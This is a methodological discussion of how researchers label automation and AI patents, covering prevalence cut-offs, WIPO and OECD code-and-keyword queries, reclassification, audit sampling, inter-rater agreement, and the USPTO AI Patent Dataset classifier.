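Hémous and colleagues count 546,733 biadic patent families in machinery for 1997 to 2011, of which 104,886 are auto90 and 61,497 are auto95. In one check they use a looser label, auto80, which sets the cut-off at the 80th percentile of main groups.

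The paper does not report the number of auto80 families with the auto90 and auto95 counts, but it can be calculated from the published overlaps. All 104,886 auto90 families are also auto80, and they make up 60.0 percent of the auto80 total, which gives about 174,800 auto80 families (104,886 ÷ 0.600). The 61,497 auto95 families make up 35.2 percent, which gives about 174,700 (61,497 ÷ 0.352). The two estimates agree to within rounding.

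| Label | Prevalence must exceed | Biadic families, 1997–2011 | Share of machinery families |
|---|---|---|---|
| auto80 | 80th percentile, between 0.27 and 0.40 | About 175,000 | 32% |
| auto90 | 0.40 | 104,886 | 19% |
| auto95 | 0.48 | 61,497 | 11% |

Lowering the threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile adds 43,389 families and makes the automation group 71 percent larger. Lowering it to the 80th percentile adds another 70,000. The percentages of families admitted are also about twice what the names suggest. Auto95 admits the top 5 percent of main groups but 11 percent of families, because a family needs only one passing category and some families pass on a pair or a combination.

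The families that a looser cut-off adds are less certain to be automation. A family that is auto90 but not auto95 has no category with a prevalence above 0.48, so most patents in each of its categories contain no keyword. The highest prevalence is lower still in families that only auto80 picks up. A looser label finds more of the true automation patents but also includes more that are not automation, and which effect matters more depends on the use. A label that is too strict distorts a count of automation, while one that is too loose does more harm to a comparison between automation and other machinery, because both groups would then contain some of each.

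Hémous and colleagues deal with the second problem by using both cut-offs. Their automation group is auto95, and their comparison group is the machinery outside auto90, about 442,000 families. The 43,389 families in between belong to neither group. This is a sensible way to handle doubtful cases in any study that needs a clean contrast, but it doesn't work for an exposure share, where every patent has to be counted as automation or not.

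The cut-off affects trends as well as levels. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues report the automation share of biadic machinery families under both the stricter and the looser label. The difference is the share of families that meet only the looser one.

| Year | auto90 | auto95 | auto90 but not auto95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 17.4% | 9.5% | 7.9% |
| 1994 | 14.8% | 7.6% | 7.2% |
| 2015 | 26.8% | 18.9% | 7.9% |

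Between 1994 and 2015 the auto95 share grew to 2.5 times its earlier level, while the auto90 share grew to 1.8 times. In percentage points the two rose by almost the same amount, because families that met the auto90 threshold but not the auto95 threshold stayed at 7 to 8 percent of machinery. Nearly all the growth came from the categories with the highest prevalence. The choice of threshold therefore affects proportional growth much more than growth in percentage points.

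A researcher can also avoid a cut-off by weighting each family by the highest prevalence among its categories. A family in B25J9 would then count as 0.86 of an automation patent, one in B65G1 as 0.58, and one in B23P6 as 0.26. A rise in prevalence from 0.47 to 0.49 would no longer move a category from zero to full weight. The drawback is that most machinery patents belong to low-prevalence categories. A hundred families at 0.18, the median for main groups, would add as much to the total as 21 families in B25J9.

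### A cut-off that depends on the other codes

The thresholds 0.40 and 0.48 are the 90th and 95th percentiles of prevalence among main groups in machinery, not judgements about how much automation a category needs. About one main group in twenty will therefore be auto95 no matter how automated the field is. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues call the thresholds "to some extent arbitrary" and note that other researchers can easily choose different ones.

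The two thresholds therefore interact. If the minimum count for "automat*" rose from five to ten, fewer patents would match, prevalence would fall in most categories, and the 95th percentile would fall with it. About 49 main groups would still pass, but the mix would shift towards groups that rely on robot words. Similarly, if patent descriptions became longer in every field alike, the 95th percentile would rise with prevalence and cancel out the effect. A field whose descriptions were long relative to other fields, however, would move up the ranking.

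The percentile also depends on which codes are ranked. The number of machinery main groups has changed slightly between versions of the study, and the cut-offs have changed too.

| Version | Main groups | auto90 cut-off | auto95 cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,009 | 0.386 | 0.477 |
| 2022 | 986 | 0.396 | 0.480 |
| 2024 | 983 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

These shifts are small, but they relabel some main groups. Roughly 49 main groups have a prevalence between 0.40 and 0.48, so a shift of 0.01 in that range relabels about six of them. The main groups lie closer together between 0.27 and 0.40, where the same shift relabels about eleven. Looser cut-offs are therefore more sensitive to small changes in the ranking.

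In the 2022 version of *Induced Automation*, Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues state that they never modified the classification after running their regressions. This is an important safeguard, because someone who sees the results for each cut-off they try can nearly always find one that gives the result they want. The list of machinery codes changed after the 2020 version had reported regressions, which is a little hard to reconcile with a strict reading of that statement, but the changes look too small to be a search for better results.

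A threshold set at a percentile of one set of codes can select a very different share of another. The distributions for 6-digit codes and pairs of subclasses are similar, with median prevalences of 0.18 and 0.14. Combinations with G05 or G06 have a median prevalence of 0.54, which is above the auto95 cut-off.

| Kind of category | Number | Median prevalence | Number that are auto95 | Share that are auto95 |
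|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main groups | 983 | 0.18 | 50 | 5% |
| Pairs of subclasses | 1,100 | 0.14 | 63 | 6% |
| Combinations with G05 or G06 | 25 | 0.54 | 15 | 60% |

Hémous and colleagues expected this, because much of automation happens in control systems and computing. Using one cut-off for all three kinds of category seems right, because a prevalence of 0.54 is equally strong evidence whichever kind it comes from. A separate cut-off at the combinations' own 95th percentile, 0.86, would let only one or two of the 25 pass. But because so many combinations pass, adding a control or computing code to a machinery patent makes the automation label very likely, even if the computer only logs temperatures.

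The combinations are few but cover 23 percent of auto95 families, compared with 42 percent for the pairs and 83 percent for the main groups. These figures overlap because a family can qualify in several ways. Using main groups alone would be simpler but would miss about 17 percent of auto95 families, some 10,300, because those families qualify only through a pair or a combination.

Researchers who apply the method to another technology have to choose between keeping the 95th-percentile rule and keeping the 0.48 cut-off. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that keyword prevalence is generally higher in machinery main groups than in others, so the 95th percentile across all fields would very probably be lower than 0.48. The gap could be extreme for a technology with rarer keywords. If AI terms appeared in 2 percent of patents in a typical main group and in 6 percent at the 95th percentile,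 the percentile rule would label the top groups as AI even where 94 percent of their patents contained no AI terms. A fixed cut-off of 0.48 might label almost nothing. It would then be sensible to label patents individually, at least outside the few groups where the terms are common.

### Whether the labels hold over time

The labels depend on which years of text are used to calculate prevalence. If codes moved in and out of the automation group from one decade to the next, a label based on four decades of pooled text would not fit any single period well. The comparison of early and late texts in the previous section gave a correlation of 0.85. A similar test uses only texts from 1997 to 2011, the period of the main regressions.

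With those texts alone, 52,027 of the 61,497 auto95 families (84.6 percent) keep the label, 9,470 lose it, and 5,752 other families gain it. The Jaccard similarity between the two sets, the number of families in both divided by the number in either, is 77 percent. The two versions agree on 97 percent of all machinery families, but this overstates how closely they agree on which families to label, because most of the agreement concerns families that neither version labels.

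The choice of cut-off affects the measured amount of automation far more than the choice of years. Using the shorter period changes the total by only 6 percent, from 61,497 to 57,779, whereas moving from auto95 to auto90 changes it by 71 percent. The years matter more for individual families than the totals suggest, since about one family in six loses its label. Some of that turnover probably comes from sampling error and not from real change. A shorter period leaves fewer texts in each category, so a category close to the cut-off can fall on either side of it, and all its families move with it.

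The correlation of 0.85 between the two halves is also the fairest one to quote, because the halves have no texts in common. The prevalence for 1997 to 2011 has a correlation of 0.96 with the prevalence for the whole period, but some of that agreement is automatic because the whole period includes the texts from 1997 to 2011.

A high correlation means that the codes stayed in roughly the same order, but it would not reveal a general rise in prevalence. Prevalence in the average main group rose slightly, from 0.192 in the first half to 0.217 in the second. Weighted by the number of patents, it rose only from 0.202 to 0.207, so smaller groups must account for most of the increase. Longer descriptions, new vocabulary and a real spread of automation would all produce such a rise, and prevalence alone can't distinguish between them.

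If the researcher recalculates a percentile cut-off for each period, it rises with the average and so offsets an increase of this kind. With a fixed cut-off, more groups would pass in the later years. A study of growth in automation can avoid this problem by labelling the codes once and applying the same labels to every year. Hémous and colleagues do this, so the rise in their automation share between 1994 and 2015 comes entirely from a shift in patenting towards codes that already had the label.

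## Combining keywords with classification codes

In most searches for AI and robot patents, researchers pick codes directly from the patent offices' classification schemes, write a keyword list, or combine the two in one query. They do not use the prevalence calculation that Hémous and colleagues use.

### Codes, keywords or both

A search by codes alone might count every patent in G06N as an AI patent, or every patent in B25J as a robot patent. Older studies of United States patents identified robots by class 901 of the system that the CPC replaced in 2015. Searching by code does not require a patent's text, so it works as well on a Japanese patent as on an English one, and examiners choose the codes after reading the application. *AI Skills for Life and Work*, a British government study of United States patents from 2014 to 2023, defines its areas of AI by patent class and then counts keywords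 to see what kinds of knowledge each area involves.

Gao and Wang (2023), in *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research*, use keywords alone, without classification codes, to identify AI patents among 7.1 million United States patents granted between 1976 and 2019. Keywords can find AI in any field of technology, but they also bring in the ambiguous matches described earlier, such as patents on electrical transformers.

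A researcher who combines keywords with classification codes has to choose between OR and AND. With OR, a patent counts if it has either a listed code or a keyword, while AND requires both. The table shows a made-up set of 1,000 patents, of which 100 are truly about AI.

| Search | Patents found | Truly AI | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes alone | 50 | 40 | 80% | 40% |
| Keywords alone | 90 | 60 | 67% | 60% |
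| Code OR keyword | 109 | 70 | 64% | 70% |
| Code AND keyword | 31 | 30 | 97% | 30% |

OR finds 70 of the 100 AI patents, because the codes add ten that the keywords miss. Its recall can never be lower than that of either search alone. But it also includes the wrong patents from both searches, so its precision here is slightly lower than that of keywords alone. AND excludes nearly all of these, since only one has both a code and a keyword, but it misses 70 of the 100 AI patents.

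The gain in precision from AND depends on the two searches wrongly including different patents. If all ten patents that the codes wrongly include also contain a keyword, AND would return 40 patents, ten of them wrong. Its precision would be 75 percent, lower than that of the codes alone.

Cockburn, Henderson and Stern joined their title search and two patent classes with OR. Using AND instead would have excluded more than four-fifths of their patents.

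### Three ways into WIPO's AI collection

WIPO's 2019 report on AI patents uses both operators in one search. Its background paper, *Data collection method and clustering scheme* (Gojon, Migeon and colleagues, 2018), prints the whole query, so anyone can copy or criticize it. The search covered a commercial database of about 59.3 million patent families from more than a hundred patent offices, with no limit on year or country. A family enters the collection if it meets any of three conditions.

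| Condition | What the family needs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Code alone | A CPC code from a list of AI codes | G06N3 (neural networks); H04R25/507 (hearing aids with neural networks or fuzzy logic) |
| Keyword alone | A term specific to AI | "Machine learning", "neural network", "expert system", "random forest" |
| Code and keyword together | A broader code and a looser term | G06T7 (image analysis) with "training data set"; H04R25 (hearing aids) with "clustering" |

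Hearing aids show why some codes need a keyword. The CPC has a narrow code for hearing aids that use neural networks or fuzzy logic, and Gojon and colleagues accept that code without a keyword. The IPC is coarser and puts all hearing aids in H04R25, so a family with only the IPC code must also contain one of the looser terms. Those terms, such as "objective function" and "regression model", come from general computing and mathematics, and by themselves would match many patents unrelated to AI.

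The keywords have to appear in the title, the abstract, the claims or a statement of the invention's purpose that software extracts from the description. Gojon and colleagues left out the full text to avoid many false positives. They searched only in English, relying on machine translation for many foreign patents. When they repeated part of the search with Chinese, Japanese and Korean terms to check for missed patents, the English list had already caught 98 percent of the results, and most of the remaining 781 patent families were irrelevant.

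The next table applies the query to five invented patents.

| Invented patent | Code | Term in the searched text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing aid that adapts to a room | H04R25/507 | Not needed | In, by code alone |
| Weeding machine that recognizes weeds | A01B (soil working) | "Deep learning" | In, by keyword alone |
| Program that finds cracks in photographs of bridges | G06T7 | "Training data set" | In, by code and keyword |
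| Program that prices insurance | G06Q40 (finance and insurance) | "Regression model" | Out |
| Radar cruise control for cars | B60W30/14 (adaptive cruise control) | None | In, by code alone |

The cruise control is probably a false positive. Adaptive cruise control can work by simple rules, but the CPC code alone is enough for the AI label. The list of supposedly AI-specific codes also includes all of G05D1, which covers autopilots for ships and aircraft, and G06F17/16, which covers matrix calculations. Both are odd choices for codes that count without a keyword match. Using this search to measure exposure would probably overstate AI in the car industry, where such codes are common.

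Requiring both a keyword and a classification code still lets in some false matches. "Embedding" is one of the looser keywords. AI researchers use it for turning text or images into lists of numbers, but it also commonly describes hiding a watermark in a file. Because the broad list includes the codes for protecting data (G06F21), a watermark patent can meet both conditions for reasons unrelated to AI. Gojon and colleagues found watermarks among the false matches in their first set of results, along with database management and advertising. Most of the false matches were automation patents filed before 1975, which entered through codes that were not specific to AI. Removing the false matches cut the collection by 8 percent, from 369,211 patent families to 339,828.

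Gojon and colleagues tested each code by reading samples of its patents, but they report no precision or recall for the finished query. In a comparison by Hötte and colleagues, the query found about three times as many United States patents as the keyword list of Cockburn, Henderson and Stern.

### Copying codes from the PATENTSCOPE AI Index

The PATENTSCOPE AI Index also combines phrases with classification codes. WIPO sorts its queries into AI techniques (such as fuzzy logic), functions (such as speech recognition) and fields of application (such as agriculture), and each technique, function or field has its own row of phrases and codes.

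The rows differ a lot in how much they depend on codes. Neural networks have 29 CPC codes, spread across fields from welding to wind turbines, but only two IPC codes. Support vector machines, an older technique for sorting data into classes, have no codes, so a search can find them only by keyword.

The codes in a single row of the index are not enough to identify AI patents. The agriculture row lists class A01, which covers all of farming, and the robotics row lists B25J9, which covers factory robots with or without AI. In the 2019 report, Gojon and colleagues used such topics to sort patent families that were already in the AI collection. A researcher who used the agriculture codes without the rest of the search would count patents on ordinary tractors as AI patents.

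### The OECD's search

The OECD has built its own AI search twice. In 2020, Baruffaldi and colleagues measured AI in scientific papers, open-source software and patents for the OECD's *Identifying and measuring developments in artificial intelligence*. They estimated that AI made up more than 2.3 percent of patent families in 2017 at the IP5, the five largest patent offices (Europe, the United States, China, Japan and South Korea).

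Their search, like WIPO's, uses both codes and keywords. The keyword list, its most reused part, is divided into generic terms, approaches to AI, and applications. *A Deep Learning procedure for the identification of Artificial Intelligence technologies* (D'Alessandro, 2025) describes how labour economists adapted the list to job advertisements, which have no classification codes to check keywords against. Squicciarini and Nachtigall counted an advertisement as AI only if it mentioned at least two different terms. Borgonovi and colleagues later required either two generic terms or one specific term.

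Requiring a second keyword is another way to use AND, and it could work for patents too. It would suit patents whose classification codes are missing or too coarse, but it could miss inventions that are clearly about AI if their short abstracts contain only one AI term.

The second search comes from the OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025). It also combines CPC groups with AI keywords, but the OECD designed it to be updated regularly. The researchers added terms for recent developments such as generative AI, then identified which CPC groups belong to AI, and then validated the result with help from patent examiners from Australia and France. This search is probably a better starting point for a new study than the 2018 WIPO query, which predates large language models and several of the codes that now matter most.

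### Robots and AI in European patents

Gathmann and Grimm (2022), in *The Diffusion of Digital Technologies and its Consequences in the Labor Market*, apply a simpler combination to study how AI and robots affected jobs in German districts. They use European Patent Office documents from 1990 to 2018 and label each patent separately.

A patent counts as robotics if it has the code B25J9, for programme-controlled manipulators, or if a robot keyword appears in its title or abstract. For AI, Gathmann and Grimm take all patents with an AI code from WIPO's list, then add those whose title or abstract contains at least one term from a list they merged from WIPO's and the OECD's. Under both definitions a code or a keyword is enough, and neither has a condition that requires both, as WIPO's definition does.

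| | Robotics | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents found | 14,235 | 10,311 |
| With at least one keyword | 92% | 90% |
| Found by code only | 8% | 10% |
| Left after removing search reports, corrections and similar papers | About 11,000 | About 7,000 |

Without the codes, the AI search would have missed only about a thousand documents. That is surprisingly few, since WIPO's list includes whole groups for speech and pattern recognition with no keyword required. Gathmann and Grimm seem to have used only the narrowest codes on the list. Their examples, such as a code for interactive television that uses learning algorithms, are consistent with this.

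They kept their keyword list much shorter than WIPO's because, they say, WIPO's includes words such as "network", "algorithm" and "logic", which appear in many unrelated patents. This criticism applies more to the key phrases in the PATENTSCOPE index, which lists "neural" and "network" separately, than to WIPO's main query, where "network" counts only in phrases such as "neural network" and "Bayesian network". A researcher who copies the index has to join the separate words back into phrases.

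Gathmann and Grimm do not search the claims or the description, because lawyers write them in generic language to widen the protection. About 670,000 patent grants, or 30 percent, had no abstract. They filled in about 450,000 abstracts from other members of the same patent family and dropped the remaining grants. They also dropped documents with no English text, which cut the sample by 7 percent. Classification codes could have labelled some of these patents without any text, but Gathmann and Grimm removed them before searching by code. German machine makers often file in German, so the robot count may be somewhat too low.

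The later versions keep the same basic design. Gathmann and Grimm (2023), in *Advances in Digital Technologies in Europe and their Local Labor Market Effects*, again find that AI spread later than robots but across a broader range of industries. In their August 2023 conference slides, they describe the classification simply as keyword-based, which is nearly accurate when codes alone account for a tenth of the patents or less.

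### How this differs from a prevalence threshold

Gathmann and Grimm use codes and keywords as two separate ways to label a patent, whereas under a prevalence threshold the keywords only help choose the codes. The two methods can disagree about the same patent, as in these examples, where each patent has only the code shown.

| Patent | Gathmann and Grimm (robotics) | Hémous and colleagues (auto95) |
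|---|---|---|
| B25J9 (programme-controlled manipulators), no keyword | Labelled | Labelled |
| B65G1 (warehouse storage), no keyword | Not labelled | Labelled |
| B23P6 (repair), "robot" in the abstract | Labelled | Not labelled |

Some disagreement is natural because robots are only one kind of automation, but the methods would differ in the same way even if both measured robots.

The methods also treat time differently. If warehouse patents begin to mention robots in 2010, Gathmann and Grimm's count rises from that year, while the fixed labels of Hémous and colleagues stay the same. The rising count is an advantage in a study of how a technology spreads, provided that inventors are not just using the word more often for the same technology.

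Researchers who label patents one by one can still use prevalence to test the codes they plan to accept without a keyword. Prevalence is 0.86 for B25J9, which supports Gathmann and Grimm's choice. The same calculation for adaptive cruise control, using AI keywords, would test whether that code belongs on WIPO's list. A low figure wouldn't prove that it doesn't, since patents can describe AI in other words, but it would be a good reason to read a sample.

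### AI inside other fields

An invention that merely uses a standard neural network, like the tumour detector described earlier, may have no G06N code. According to *Rise of the machines?* by the law firm Marks & Clerk, a G06N3 code indicates that the innovation lies in the neural network or a related model.

Mondaq's *What is classified as an AI application?* notes that a European application is more likely to get a code for its field of use if a claim mentions that field. Among some 4,000 European applications published from 2016 to 2020, the codes that most often accompanied G06N were for pattern recognition and image analysis. Because this list covers only patents with a G06N code, it can't show how many AI patents lack one.

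Missing codes distort measured exposure because they are more common in some industries than in others. Suppose the software industry has 100 AI patents, 80 of them in G06N, and food machinery has 50, ten of them in G06N. Software has twice as many AI patents, but a search by G06N alone would find eight times as many. Adding keywords with OR reduces the error, which is why Gojon et al. and Gathmann and Grimm both do it.

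### Codes that change after the invention

Patent Classification Explorer's *AI and Machine Learning Patent Classification* records that computer vision split from G06K into its own subclass, G06V, in 2022. When an inventor filed a patent on image recognition in 2005, the code that now describes the invention did not exist.

Because offices reclassify old patents, a database can show newer codes than the printed patent. Current codes are normally the better choice for a time series, because with the printed codes machine learning would seem to begin in 2019, when G06N20 appeared, and then rise sharply. Reclassification takes time, however, so in a database extract made soon after a revision, some patents may have the new code and others only the old one.

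Old code lists cause the opposite problem. The WIPO query of 2018 looks for machine learning in G06N99/005 and for pattern recognition in G06K9, and the PATENTSCOPE index still lists both. Offices have since moved most of this material elsewhere. A researcher who runs the old query on current data will find few patents under those codes, and the three conditions of the query will suffer to different degrees:

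- The condition that accepts a code alone misses every patent that has moved to a code outside the list.
- The condition that accepts a keyword alone works as before.
- The condition that requires both can fail even when the keyword is present, because the code that should accompany it has gone.

A patent on reading handwritten forms might mention "character recognition" in its abstract and no other listed term. In 2018, its G06K9 code was enough for the AI label. Its code is now in G06V, which the search does not list, and "character recognition" is one of the looser terms that count only with a listed code. The search therefore misses the patent. The measured number of AI patents on handwriting would collapse even if inventors filed as many as before.

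Researchers can update an outdated code list by looking up what replaced each old code in the tables that patent offices publish with every revision, then adding the new codes. This takes some judgement, because an old code may split into several new ones, not all of which will concern AI. New topics need a separate check. D'Alessandro warns that a fixed scheme will lag and miss new subfields unless someone recalibrates it regularly. Researchers should record both the code list and the date of the database extract.

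### Differences between offices

A single invention can also get different codes in different countries. Japan's patent office has two further systems, FI and F-terms, which apply only to applications filed there. Gojon and colleagues treat each system separately because they differ in scope, completeness and precision. For Japan this made little difference, since 99 percent of the patents they found through the Japanese codes also had IPC codes, and the other parts of the query had already found the vast majority.

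The difference between the CPC and the IPC is a more serious problem. In WIPO's query, a CPC code for neural networks is enough to count a patent as AI, but the matching IPC code also needs a keyword. An invention filed only at an office that doesn't use the CPC therefore faces a stricter test than the same invention filed in Europe as well. This adds to the bias towards multinational firms, whose patent families collect codes from several offices. Restricting the sample to biadic families narrows this gap. Researchers can also rerun the search with only IPC codes to see whether the ranking of countries or industries changes.

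## Measuring false positives and false negatives

To find which patents a method has mislabelled, people have to read a sample and compare their own labels with the method's. Bessen and Hunt did this for software, using 400 patents. In 2020, USPTO examiners read 800 patent documents to test a machine learning classifier for AI. The same steps work for a keyword list.

### Writing down what counts

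Before they start, readers need a written definition that lists the technologies that count as AI. The USPTO reviewed the literature, consulted examiners who handle AI applications, and settled on eight: machine learning, computer vision, natural language processing, speech, knowledge processing, planning and control, AI hardware, and evolutionary computation, which searches for good solutions by imitating natural selection.

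The definition must also specify how important the technology has to be to the invention. Pairolero and colleagues describe a rule under which a patent contains AI if its abstract or claims describe the use of at least one of the eight technologies, whether or not the AI is the new part. For a study of which firms invent AI, it might be better to count only patents in which the AI itself is new. The broad rule is probably better for a study of workers, because a packing machine affects packers just as much whether its vision system is newly invented or bought in.

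The definition should include hard cases as examples. Many patents describe a device that receives a signal, processes it and adjusts something, and the reviewers who worked with Pairolero and colleagues found it hard to say when such a device counts as AI. A rule such as "count it only if the device learns from data or chooses between several plans" is debatable, but two readers could apply it the same way. For automation, the equivalent hard case is a machine that speeds up a worker without taking over any of their tasks.

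### Reading the patents blind

The auditor then draws two random samples, one from the patents that the method labelled and one from those it did not. If the method labels 5 percent of patents, a single sample of 400 from all patents would include only about 20 labelled ones, too few to measure precision. Both samples should come from the patents that the study uses, because error rates for all patents may not hold for, for example, machinery patents from a particular decade.

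The auditor mixes the two samples and removes the labels and any keyword highlighting, because readers who know a patent came from the labelled group may look for reasons to agree with the label. Two people read every patent separately, and a third settles any disagreements.

The USPTO used four examiners, paired in all six possible ways, and a fifth to settle disagreements. The table shows their verdicts on 368 documents that the USPTO had not used to train its classifier.

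| | Second examiner: AI | Second examiner: not AI |
|---|---|---|
| First examiner: AI | 31 | 43 |
| First examiner: not AI | 41 | 253 |

The examiners agreed on 284 of the 368 documents, or 77 percent. That sounds respectable, but most of the agreement concerns documents that obviously have nothing to do with AI. Each side called about 20 percent of the documents AI, so two people guessing at those rates would agree 68 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

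kappa = (0.772 − 0.682) ÷ (1 − 0.682) = 0.28

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.28 is weak. At least one examiner called 115 of the documents AI, but both did so for only 31.

The fifth examiner ruled that nine of the 84 disputed documents were AI, which brought the total to 40, or 11 percent of the sample. If the examiner had classed half of the disputed documents as AI, the total would have been 73, or 20 percent. One person's reading of the definition therefore strongly affected the ground truth. An auditor can show how much this matters by reporting the results twice, once counting only the patents that both readers called AI and once counting those that either did.

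The USPTO also measured the examiners against the final rulings and put their precision at 35 percent and their recall at 82 percent. That calculation counts a disputed document twice and an agreed one once, which understates the examiners' accuracy. If each examiner's verdict counts once, their precision is 49 percent (71 of their 146 AI labels were right) and their recall is 89 percent (they gave 71 of the 80 AI labels they should have given). A classifier with 50 percent precision on these documents would therefore be about as precise as one experienced examiner reading alone.

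### Why missed patents cost more to find

Estimating precision requires only the labelled sample, but estimating recall also requires an estimate of how many AI patents the method missed, and these are scattered among a very large number of unlabelled patents. The next table shows a made-up audit of 100,000 patents in which readers spend equal effort on the labelled and unlabelled groups.

| | Labelled AI | Not labelled |
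|---|---|---|
| Patents in the group | 8,000 | 92,000 |
| Patents read | 400 | 400 |
| Truly AI among those read | 320 | 8 |
| Estimated AI patents in the whole group | 6,400 | 1,840 |

Precision is 320 of 400, or 80 percent, and recall is 6,400 ÷ (6,400 + 1,840), or 78 percent. The recall estimate is less certain. Wilson's method, which suits small counts, gives 95 percent confidence intervals of 76 to 84 percent for precision and 1.0 to 3.9 percent for the share of AI patents among the unlabelled ones. The latter range corresponds to about 940 to 3,590 missed patents, so recall could be anywhere from 64 to 87 percent.

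The difference arises because each labelled patent in the sample represents 20 patents, while each unlabelled one represents 230. If the readers had found ten missed patents instead of eight, the estimate of missed patents would have risen by 460. At the actual rate, they would have to read about 5,000 unlabelled patents to find 100 missed ones.

An auditor can read somewhat fewer patents by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, for example among unlabelled patents with a computing code, and then weighting each group by its size. This reduction depends on the remaining patents containing almost no AI. If the auditor reads only 100 of 80,000 seemingly unrelated patents and one turns out to be an AI patent, it counts as 800 missed patents and dominates the estimate.

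Checking only how many known AI patents the method finds takes much less work than using an unlabelled sample, but it can be misleading because the known patents tend to be the obvious ones, as the USPTO's test shows.

### Precision depends on the base rate

The same method has lower precision where AI patents are rarer. Precision depends on recall (r), on the false positive rate (f), which is the share of non-AI patents that the method labels as AI, and on the base rate (b):

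precision = r × b ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The table applies this to a keyword list with a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 3 percent.

| Base rate | Correct labels per 1,000 patents | Wrong labels per 1,000 patents | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 15 | 97% |
| 20% | 180 | 24 | 88% |
| 10% | 90 | 27 | 77% |
| 2% | 18 | 29 | 38% |

The number of false positives hardly changes across the last three rows because non-AI patents are the large majority in each. The number of true positives falls in proportion to the base rate. To reach 80 percent precision when 2 percent of patents are AI, the same list would need a false positive rate below 0.5 percent.

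A keyword list's precision depends on how common AI patents are in the sample, so a precision figure from one setting does not transfer to another. A list with good precision in computing may have poor precision in textiles, and one that works for 2020 patents may produce mostly false positives in 1985, when AI was rarer. An audit should report its sample's base rate next to its precision, and preferably the false positive rate as well, so that others can estimate the list's precision in their own data.

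### How the USPTO built its AI dataset

The USPTO's Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset labels United States patents and published applications with a classifier instead of a keyword list. The classifier learned from a set of AI patents, which the USPTO calls seeds, and a set of non-AI patents, the anti-seeds. The USPTO chose these examples by a search and a random draw, and people checked only samples of them, although Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe the examples as manually labelled in *AI Patents in the United States and China*.

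To find seeds, the USPTO generally looked for documents that several classification systems placed in the same field of AI. A seed for machine learning, for example, had to have a relevant code in each of the CPC, the older United States system and a commercial index called Derwent. The search was deliberately narrow and found 959 seeds for machine learning and only 82 for evolutionary computation.

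To keep the anti-seeds safely unrelated to AI, the USPTO first excluded every document closely linked to each field's seeds, including members of the same patent families, documents that cited the seeds or were cited by them, and documents with CPC codes at least 50 times as common among the seeds as among all patents. It then excluded the family members and citations of that wider group. For machine learning, these steps removed about 530,000 documents, and the USPTO drew 15,000 anti-seeds at random from the remaining 11.2 million.

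Examiners read 216 documents from each set and judged 199 of the seeds (92 percent) to be AI and 200 of the anti-seeds (93 percent) not to be. The training data are clean relative to how often the examiners disagreed with each other.

The USPTO then trained one classifier for each of the eight fields. A program called word2vec turns every word of the abstract and claims into 300 numbers, chosen so that words from similar contexts get similar numbers. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes words in order and carries information forward, condenses the text. Another part of the network processes the document's citations. A document that scores at least 0.5 out of 1 gets the label for that field, and a document with any of the eight labels counts as AI. In the October 2020 version, 1.26 million of 11.7 million documents, or 10.8 percent, counted as AI.

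### What the examiners found

The 368 documents come from outside the seeds and anti-seeds, which together make up about 1 percent of all documents, so they are a fair sample of the whole collection. The USPTO used them to test its classifier and its recreations of two earlier searches, WIPO's query and the title and class search by Cockburn, Henderson and Stern. The examiners' final rulings are treated as correct. Brackets show 95 percent Wilson intervals calculated from the published counts.

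| Method | Documents labelled AI | Of these, truly AI | Precision | Recall (of 40 AI documents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPTO classifier, 2020 | 37 | 15 | 41% (26–57) | 38% (24–53) |
| WIPO query | 6 | 4 | 67% (30–90) | 10% (4–23) |
| Cockburn, Henderson and Stern | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0% (0–9) |

The classifier clearly found more of the AI documents than either search. Its precision may well be lower than that of WIPO's query, but six labelled documents are too few to tell. The USPTO reports zero precision for the third method, which is harsh because that search labelled nothing in the sample and so made no wrong labels. That search returns about 52,000 documents from the whole collection, so a sample of 368 would contain only one or two of them on average, and none about one time in five.

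All three methods score poorly, but the classifier's total is close to the examiners' total. It labelled 37 documents and the examiners found 40, a small gap because its 22 false positives nearly offset its 25 false negatives. Across the whole collection, it labelled 10.8 percent of documents, compared with an estimated 10.9 percent based on the examiners' sample. A plausible total is therefore no evidence that a method identifies the right patents.

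A classifier with a lower overall score can still be better for ranking countries and firms. *Large Language Models, Encoder Architectures and Hybrid Approaches for Patent Classification* (Emer, Lippi and colleagues, 2026) compared models that assign CPC codes and found that the one with the lower accuracy score produced rankings closer to the true ones.

Miric, Jia and Huang (2023), in *Using supervised machine learning for large‐scale classification in management research*, use AI patents to argue that models trained on labelled examples can replace keyword dictionaries. The USPTO's results support this claim for recall, at least against these two searches, but do not settle it for precision. They also don't cover a full-text keyword search like the one used by Hémous and colleagues.

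### The 2023 version

Pairolero and colleagues dropped the citations from the classifier and replaced word2vec with BERT for Patents, a language model trained on patent text that represents a word differently depending on the words around it. Because seeds and anti-seeds cover only the clear cases, they added 1,147 documents on which an earlier model had been most uncertain, labelled by graduate students in AI. They also added examples published from 2019 onwards and the documents from the examiners' 800 on which both readers had agreed.

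Because of that last addition, the new classifier trained on many of the 368 documents, so they can no longer serve as a test. Pairolero and colleagues instead compared the two versions where they disagreed. Among documents published up to 2020, the new version labels about 2.3 million as AI and the old one about 1.5 million. They agree on only 1.2 million, or 45 percent of the documents that at least one of them labels as AI.

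The published scores for the two versions on such disagreements come from only 30 documents, all from 2019.

| | New version | Old version |
|---|---|---|
| Documents labelled AI | 22 | 8 |
| Of these, truly AI | 15 | 4 |
| Precision | 68% (47–84) | 50% (22–78) |
| Recall (of 19 AI documents) | 79% (57–91) | 21% (9–43) |

Because the sample contains only documents on which the two versions disagree, exactly one version finds each AI document, and the two recall figures must add up to 100 percent. The new version's 79 percent means that it found 15 of the 19 AI documents in the sample. This does not estimate the share of all AI patents that it finds. Including the AI documents that both versions label would raise that share, and including those that both miss would lower it.

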